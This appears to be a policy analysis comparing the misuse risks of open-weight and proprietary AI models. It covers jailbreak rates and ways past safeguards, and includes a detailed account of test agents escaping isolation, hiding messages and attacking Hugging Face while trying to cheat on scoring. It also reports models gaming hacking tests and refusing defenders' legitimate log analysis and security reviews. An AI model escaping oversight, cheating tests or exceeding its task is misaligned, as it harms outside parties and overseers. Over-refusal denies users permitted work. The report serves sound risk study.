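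This contrast is much stronger for hacking than for biology. According to the Chinese technology site 36Kr, the proprietary models did not refuse SaferAI's biology tasks either. Those tasks were dual-use, meaning a legitimate scientist might ask for the same help, so a provider has good reason to allow many of them. CAISI did find a difference in biology, where GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

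Refusals are a poor guide to how much risk an open model adds, since people can remove them. The gap of a few months in ability between open and proprietary models matters more. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and if CAISI's overall comparison holds for biology, anyone with suitable hardware can now run a more capable model in private. Nobody has repeated the trial with such a model, so the 1.4-fold estimate may already be too low.

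Test scores also don't establish how much a model adds to existing risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score around 52% on a virology test where experts score about 22%, yet it describes the evidence of biological uplift as ambiguous and uneven between stages of an attack. Researchers can watch a model carry out a complete hacking attack on a simulated network, but the paper found no single equivalent test for biological attacks.

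### Sexual abuse imagery and intimate images

The evidence of harm from open models is much clearer for sexual images than for biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open image generators had already added considerably to the risk of people making sexual images of others without their consent.

This abuse predates open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models made it easier to target a particular person. Someone can fine-tune an image generator on pictures of a victim, and once they share that version, others with no technical skill can use it. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so people can use them without the costs that keep most individuals from running GLM-5.3.

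AI-generated images of child sexual abuse have followed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month of 2023. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,562 realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs. The charity also found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

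These figures show a serious and growing problem, but they don't show how much of it is due to open weights. They count what analysts found, which depends partly on where the analysts looked, and they don't separate images by the model that made them. Kapoor and colleagues also worried that generated material could overwhelm the police. Investigators may spend time trying to identify a child who does not exist while a real one needs help.

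Proprietary tools have also produced abuse on a very large scale. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear or underwear, so it is not comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's count of criminal images. It still shows that keeping an image model's weights private does not prevent this kind of harm.

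Grok was easy to use, had an enormous audience and could post the results where the victim's friends would see them. In January its owner first limited the feature to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. However well these restrictions worked, the company could apply them to everyone at once, which the developer of an open image model cannot do.

The marginal risk of a new open image model may still be small. Kapoor and colleagues note that people will go on misusing existing models even if every future model has robust safeguards. A new release therefore adds harm mainly by doing what older models do badly, such as realistic video. For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues put more hope in removing models made specifically for abuse, and in getting platforms to take down the images, than in restricting image generators generally. Neither measure works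 well against images shared in encrypted messages.

### Measurements that would settle the question

For biology, the most useful experiment would be a larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial with three groups of novices. The first would have only the internet, the second would also have proprietary models with their normal safeguards, and the third would have an open model with its safeguards removed. The difference between the last two groups' results would measure how much publication adds to a novice's abilities. As in the original trial, the tasks should use harmless materials.

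Such a trial would have to be large. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, then by a standard calculation it would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues had about 77 per group. The result would still have to be combined with an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, which has to come from intelligence and police work.

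Researchers can estimate how much an open-weight model adds to hacking risk by counting real events. They would need the number of successful break-ins and the resulting losses before and after a major open release, along with evidence from investigators about which model the attackers used. They would also need the number of flaws that defenders fixed with the same model. A rise in attacks alone would not show that the open model was responsible, because proprietary models and ordinary criminal tools improve at the same time.

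For sexual images, charities and police could take regular random samples of newly found material and try to trace each item to an open model, a proprietary service or ordinary editing software. Some items will be impossible to trace, so the results should include an "unknown" category. Comparing samples from before and after a model's release would show whether it had added to the abuse or only replaced an older tool. The counts should cover victims as well as files, since one person with a fine-tuned model can make thousands of pictures of the same child.

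## How well the safeguards of proprietary models hold

An attacker can get dangerous help from a proprietary model by using a jailbreak, misusing a fine-tuning service, taking over someone else's account, stealing the weights, or training another model on its answers. If some of these routes are easy and reliable, publishing a similar model adds little risk. There is plenty of evidence about jailbreaks and much less about the other routes. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a commercial interest in showing that their safeguards work.

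### Jailbreaks

Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that researchers have jailbroken every system they tested. He is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which unlock a range of harmful tasks. For some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and he credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards. Seven hours of specialist work is no obstacle to an intelligence agency, but it may be one to a petty criminal, whose account the provider can close before the work is finished.

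Nicola Franco, who heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks to try 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models (*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models, all from other companies, rated the answer harmful. On the attacks that all three models faced, the success rate was 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, 5.76% for the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. The attacks were cheap and needed no human expert.

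Safeguards can therefore get worse from one version to the next, although part of the rise may be because Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1. The attacking models were open-weight models that did not refuse requests, so open models can help people attack proprietary ones.

The requests ranged from copyright infringement to ransomware, so an average over all of them is a poor measure of mass harm. Both Fable models gave almost no help with ransomware or with developing attacks from software flaws, while Opus 4.8's safeguards were noticeably weaker in those areas. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation.

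A low success rate gives more protection when an attacker needs several answers. Franco's most effective attack worked on Fable 5 for about 5% of requests. If an attacker needed three different answers, each with an independent 5% chance, they would get all three about one time in 8,000. In practice the chances are not independent, because an approach that works once may work again, and a universal jailbreak might work for all three.

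### The layered safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards against hacking. A detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request instead. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse afterwards.

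In a public bug bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts to defeat these safeguards over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific tasks. The security company 0DIN reports in *One jailbreak made headlines, we already had 11* that when it tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks, some still worked.

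| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of Franco's automated attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% |
| Success rate of Anthropic's automated attacks on simple hacking tasks | 56.6% | 5.4% |
| Known jailbreaks that worked, by 0DIN's count | 91 | 11 |

Fable 5 did better in all three tests, but the size of the improvement varies a good deal. 0DIN's count for Fable 5 is a minimum because the company lost access to the model before it had finished. Anthropic also reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, the test of developing working attacks. Those attempts were undisguised, so the figure measures how well the system recognises open hacking, not how well it resists a jailbreak.

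Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the US government, the UK institute and private testers also took part in thousands of hours of safeguard testing before launch, and that no universal jailbreak was found. The company expects somebody to find one eventually. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers, who had the advantage of seeing the classifiers' scores, had already found universal jailbreaks in earlier Anthropic safeguards.

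Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass soon after the launch. The bypass led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic took it offline on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The fix took a little over two weeks and covered every customer when the model came back on 1 July. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results as the bypassed Fable 5. If so, this jailbreak gave attackers very little they could not already get.

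### Fine-tuning services and stolen accounts

In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues showed that people could use providers' fine-tuning services to remove refusals from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already done this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 for less than $0.20.

Both results come from researchers, so they show what an attacker could do, not how often such attacks happen. The provider still has more control than the developer of an open model. It can inspect the training examples, run its classifiers on the modified model, delete that model or stop offering fine-tuning for its strongest systems. These measures help only if the provider notices the problem, but once it deletes a modified model, the customer has to start again.

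Stolen accounts let attackers hide behind a legitimate customer, who may also get the bill. In December 2024 Microsoft went to court over a network that it accused of using customers' exposed credentials to break into AI services, including its own. It named four members of the network in February 2025. Microsoft said the network sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Providers can cancel a stolen credential within minutes of learning about it, but they first have to distinguish the thief's requests from the customer's.

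### Stolen weights

Only theft of the weights would give an attacker everything that publication would. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI does not report that any weights left the company, but it has since tightened access to them. Since the agents got this far by accident, a capable foreign intelligence service that was trying to might also succeed.

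Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, describes ransomware that targets trained models stored on companies' networks. The criminals apparently want the owner to pay to get the model back, so this is weak evidence about whether anyone could steal and use a frontier model.

A company that discovers a theft can warn the authorities and look for the thief, but it cannot disable the stolen copy. Theft may still be less dangerous than publication, because a state that steals a valuable model has good reason to keep it to itself, while published weights are available to everyone at once. If the thief leaks the file, the weights become available to everyone, as they would through publication.

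### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so that the new model picks up some of the older one's abilities. The copier gets neither the original weights nor the safeguards around them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September threat report again accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

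These are a competitor's accusations, and they do not establish how much of the companies' progress came from copying. Still, copying seriously weakens the case for relying on proprietary safeguards, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights. An ability that Anthropic sells under supervision could end up in a model that anyone can run unsupervised.

Fable 5 has classifiers to detect distillation, and Anthropic can ban the accounts involved, but it cannot take back answers the copier has already collected. Catching a distillation campaign halfway through therefore does less good than catching a hacker halfway through an attack, unless the copier still needs the remaining answers.

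### What the developers' misuse reports contain

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had got past Claude's safeguards and used it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work by itself, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a handful of the break-ins succeeded, and that the passwords Claude claimed to have found sometimes did not work.

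Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and investigated it for about ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims. Both sides of the argument can use this case. A proprietary model carried out most of a serious espionage operation, and its safeguards did not stop the first break-ins. But Anthropic was able to detect the operation and end it. Its methods would have detected nothing if the group had run an open model on its own computers.

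The case also counts against Joshua Saxe's view that monitoring deters attackers from relying on proprietary models. This group accepted the risk of exposure, perhaps because no open model was good enough at the time. A government has less to fear from a provider's logs than an ordinary criminal does, because it does not expect to face arrest.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking. Of these, 67.3% used AI to write malware and other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and also includes surveillance, fraud, influence campaigns, conventional weapons and biology. According to CyberScoop, its cases include Russian-aligned espionage against more than 20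 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who mass-produced software attacks.

News outlets described the biology cases differently. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says scientists used the models to develop biological weapons. The Associated Press story on WDBO refers to research that could have led to such weapons. Most biological research that could help a weapons programme also has peaceful uses, so the second description is a much weaker claim. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse.

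We cannot tell from any of these counts whether people misuse proprietary models more than open ones. Anthropic could find 832 accounts because it can see how customers use Claude. That number excludes the accounts Anthropic missed, and one person may have held several. Z.ai has no such view of how people use GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so we could learn almost nothing from an absence of reported cases. A company may also report more misuse because its monitoring improved, even if misuse fell.

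### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a proprietary developer's models did damage before any customer could use them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had cut many of the agents off from each other and from the internet, but some found ways to leave messages on an internal server and to get online. An OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of that server in early July did not understand its significance. They had the server rebuilt, which also erased the messages, and the tests resumed.

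In ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, agents try to break into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. By 8 July some agents had set up a new message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of these agents were looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on, while a few refused to take part. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public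 information from their account.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They also attacked a second outside service, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarms did not go off until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models.

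OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented this, but had not applied them to these tests. In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, though the company made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

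OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, though they do not expect those methods to be enough for more capable agents. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have ruled out. He suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

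The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes took forbidden actions to pass its hacking tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has also reported agents escaping from test environments, and METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies.

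Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face. But a developer that plans to publish its weights can have the same accident, because it also has to train and test the model first. After the accident, OpenAI could stop the tests and restrict access to the model responsible. If the model had already been public, anyone could have kept running large groups of its agents, with or without monitoring.

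### Safeguards that stop defenders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that when the company asked proprietary models to analyse its attack logs, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company ran GLM-5.2 locally instead and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours, which would normally take days. It advises other companies to have a capable local model ready before they need one, but adds that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

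Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further in an interview with Forlini, calling open source the fastest way to give all defenders the abilities that attackers have. His business depends on open models, but the refusals were still a real failure. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. However, Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to allow, so blocking such a request is a mistake by that standard.

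Some of these mistakes are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It set a larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifier that stopped Amazon's bypass also blocks ordinary programming work more often. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng describes asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check his own open-source project for security flaws. Both refused to finish the job, and his team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 instead.

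Anthropic suggests that security professionals use Opus 4.8 through a programme that verifies their identity. This may suit a company planning a security review, but it is less useful to a company that is already under attack and has not applied. The refusals also make Fable 5's good results less impressive. A provider can lower the success rate of attacks by blocking more requests, so a fair test should also report how many legitimate users the provider turns away.

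### Where the risks match and where they differ

Proprietary and open models pose about the same risk when an attacker needs only a little help that many models can give. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 seems to be such a case. The risk of an accident during testing is also similar for both kinds of developer. Stolen weights are as hard to control as published ones, though fewer people are likely to have them.

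The risks of open-weight and proprietary models differ when an attacker needs a model's most dangerous abilities over a long period. To use Fable 5 this way, the attacker would have to find a jailbreak that works on many tasks, keep it working while Anthropic updates the classifiers, and avoid a ban. With GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues got past at least 64% of the time, the attacker can keep using the same copy in private for as long as the hardware lasts. The espionage campaign of 2025 shows that a determined group can do a lot of harm before a provider reacts, though the provider eventually stopped it.

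Proprietary models also differ greatly in how well their safeguards hold. When Anthropic used automated attacks to try to get its models to do simple hacking tasks, the attacks succeeded more than half the time against Opus 4.8 and about one time in 20 against Fable 5. For tasks like these, publishing a model as capable as Opus 4.8 would therefore add much less risk than publishing Fable 5's weights. Supporters of open release have a stronger case when they compare an open model with a poorly protected proprietary one of similar ability.

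A trial that measured the added risk in biology could also test the safeguards, if the provider banned accounts as it normally does. Researchers would record how much each completed task cost and how long the provider took to notice. The trial should include both experts and novices, because a provider may stop one group and not the other.

Providers could also let outside auditors search a random sample of past conversations for serious misuse that the safeguards missed. This would give an estimate of how much goes undetected, which a list of banned accounts cannot provide. Auditors would need to protect customers' privacy, and the sample would have to be very large because serious misuse is rare.

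To compare the results, companies would need to agree on which jailbreaks matter. Anthropic is drafting a five-level scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that reveals a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but scores zero today. By the same reasoning, each new capable open model makes jailbreaks of equally capable proprietary models less important, because attackers no longer need them.

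## How far open-weight models trail in hacking ability and who uses the time

Open-weight models have usually reached each new level of hacking ability some months after the best proprietary ones. During those months, defenders with access to the better model can find and fix flaws, while attackers can get the same ability only from a provider that may notice them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag as preparation time. The value of that time depends on how long it lasts, who can use the better model and how quickly they act.

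### The lag and the time it takes to patch

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, the maintainers write a fix, and the people who run the software install it. Suppose defenders start searching for flaws on the day a new proprietary model comes out. The times below, in months, are invented.

| Software | Find the flaw | Write the fix | Install it widely | Total | With a lag of 4 months | With a lag of 7 months |
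|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 to spare | 4.5 to spare |
| Company server | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 too late | 1 to spare |
| Hospital scanner | 1 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 13 too late | 10 too late |

Three extra months of lag are decisive for the company but don't help the hospital, which would benefit far more from faster installation.

The table overstates the defenders' advantage in one respect, because nobody finds every flaw in the first month. It is also based on the assumption that attackers get no help from the proprietary model in the meantime. That is roughly true if only vetted partners can use the model, but less true if it is on general sale.

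### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability. It compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older proprietary ones on 70 short tasks, such as attacking a web application or working out what a compiled program does. A person with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

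At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

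AISI estimated from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the short tasks more because it has only a few simulated networks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing during a long task. If GLM-5.2 was only losing track, better general training could close that part of the gap without teaching the model anything new about hacking.

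The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, though repetition doesn't help much if the model keeps sticking at the same place. The short tasks allow a fairer comparison because AISI could include only those that both models being compared solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other hosts. An attacker using rented or stolen computers would have different costs.

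The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one because no defenders were watching it and setting off an alarm had no consequences. But AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also cautioned that it could not predict from the study whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two proprietary models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

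CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached much the same answer from different tests. The US centre judged the model's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, again a lag of about four months. But GLM-5.2 was far behind April's models. ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI had turned off the proprietary models' classifiers for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

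### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights were due to be released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it reached step 17 of the attack on the simulated network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable proprietary models completed it in six and seven.

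Kimi K3 was much weaker at building attacks from software flaws. The most serious outcome in ExploitBench is that the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best proprietary models did so in 20 on average. The institutes called their results preliminary, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

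Five weeks later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which closed most of that gap. In tests Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues got 50 working attacks from GLM-5.3 in 410 attempts, compared with 56 from Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. Anthropic wants the public to take GLM-5.3 seriously, but other testers have had similar results. CAISI described it on 17 September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

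Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench, and its experience shows how much such tests depend on the set-up. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The testers then found that the model had submitted nothing for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed how their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it and reran the test.

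| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks that reached the most serious level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679. CAISI gave the model a higher score than the Japanese institute did, about 9.8, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the institute allowed only one.

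On 2 October the Japanese institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.2 and concluded that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open models only to a limited extent. This was a fair conclusion about GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had already been available for five weeks. A government that waits for a careful evaluation before acting may get one that describes the previous model.

ExploitBench is weaker evidence about attacks on real browsers, because it runs the JavaScript software on its own, without the barriers that normally contain a successful attack. The flaws are also public, so a model may have seen explanations of them in training. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found signs of similar memorisation in a different test, which asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3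 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model had memorised the original code, so it could notice what had changed. Proprietary models do this too, so it may not distort comparisons with open-weight models much, but it makes both kinds look better at finding unfamiliar flaws than they are.

Irregular's tests, in which models attack simulated networks, are harder to pass from memory. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

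### The newest estimates

The tests put the lag at anything from four to ten months, depending on the model and the skill.

| Open-weight model | Test | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network | Just under 7 months |
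| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined hacking tests | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's attack-building test | Under 5 months behind Mythos Preview |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The last and most recent figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, which ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was early 2026, when Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview. So GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, though it very nearly had in Anthropic's test.

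Both can be right, because an index combines several tests and GLM-5.3's abilities are uneven. Z.ai reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and Axios reports that this was better than Anthropic's Fable 5. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did worse than Western models on other security tests. An attacker who only needs help with the model's best skill may not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, but one who wants an agent to carry out a whole break-in unaided has longer to wait.

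Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap since. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a late October podcast with Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand of the newsletter Interconnects, discusses the model's surprisingly high scores. It beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index of general ability but was 20 points behind on a test of scientific computing work, and early users disagreed about how good it was. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, about two weeks after the launch. Scores for general ability do not establish how well a model hacks, since Kimi K3 was a strong general model and still failed to run its own code on any ExploitBench target.

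All these estimates measure the lag at one moment. An open model that is four months behind on the day of its release is six months behind two months later, unless a better open model has come out. Defenders therefore get a little more time than the estimates suggest, but they can't plan on it because they don't know when the next open model will be released.

### From a published fix to an attack

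The lag gives defenders time to find old flaws, but it helps much less against a danger that recurs with every security update. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive it. During this interval, which security researchers call the patch gap, an attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong and attack people still running the old version.

Working backwards from a fix to an attack used to require scarce experts. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, from June 2026, reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. The model also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Anthropic's public models could also build some attacks when the company turned off their safeguards.

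By October an open-weight model could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and colleagues at Epoch AI tried GLM-5.3 on Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its fixes early but describes them as routine improvements. The researchers gave the model a particular version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day of release, told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and then left it to work alone.

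GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report on the research, says this worked on all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of around $1,000 per version. The Russian site Linux.org.ru (2026) adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. On every version, the model also found and used an unpublished flaw to escape the part of the browser that is supposed to contain such attacks. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

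This is stronger evidence of danger than an ExploitBench score, because the target was a complete, current browser with its barriers in place. But the same approach failed on Chrome after the researchers had spent about $100,000, so the result does not apply to every browser. An attacker would also have to get people to visit the page before they received the update.

Once a model like this is public, the risk from a new fix depends less on the months between proprietary and open releases than on the days between when the fix is published and when users install it. Software makers can shorten that interval, or keep a fix out of public code until the update is ready. Epoch AI also advises them not to fix several flaws together if an attacker could combine them. A defender who uses AI to find and fix hundreds of old flaws gives attackers hundreds of new fixes to study, which adds risk if users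 can't install the fixes as fast as the flaws are found.

Hurried updates can also break things. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes two of the autumn's outages, at the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, to upgrades that went wrong. A hospital that waits a few weeks to install a fix may be acting sensibly, since a failed update can stop its work just as an attack can.

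### Lambert's forecast and "Black October"

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, some people expected disaster if criminals got hold of it. Later that month, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted more attacks on known but unpatched flaws over the following months, which would raise the risk of serious disruption and stolen data.

On 6 October, over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Lambert wrote that the alarm seemed to have been wrong, because GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open model by accident. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would be an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk.

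Serious flaws in widely used software were then announced in quick succession. They included one in the web language PHP, known as PHP2Shell, and others in GitLab, where programmers store and share code. People began to talk of "Black October". At the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a theft that Nanos and colleagues put at $6.34 billion. Their list of the autumn's incidents also includes break-ins at the password manager 1Password and at Fireworks, which hosts AI models for other companies.

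On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his forecast in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He still largely stood by it, but said he was nervous and not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a costly period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software. He conceded that some safety researchers had described the coming instability reasonably, though he still thought others had exaggerated. He wrote that the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products.

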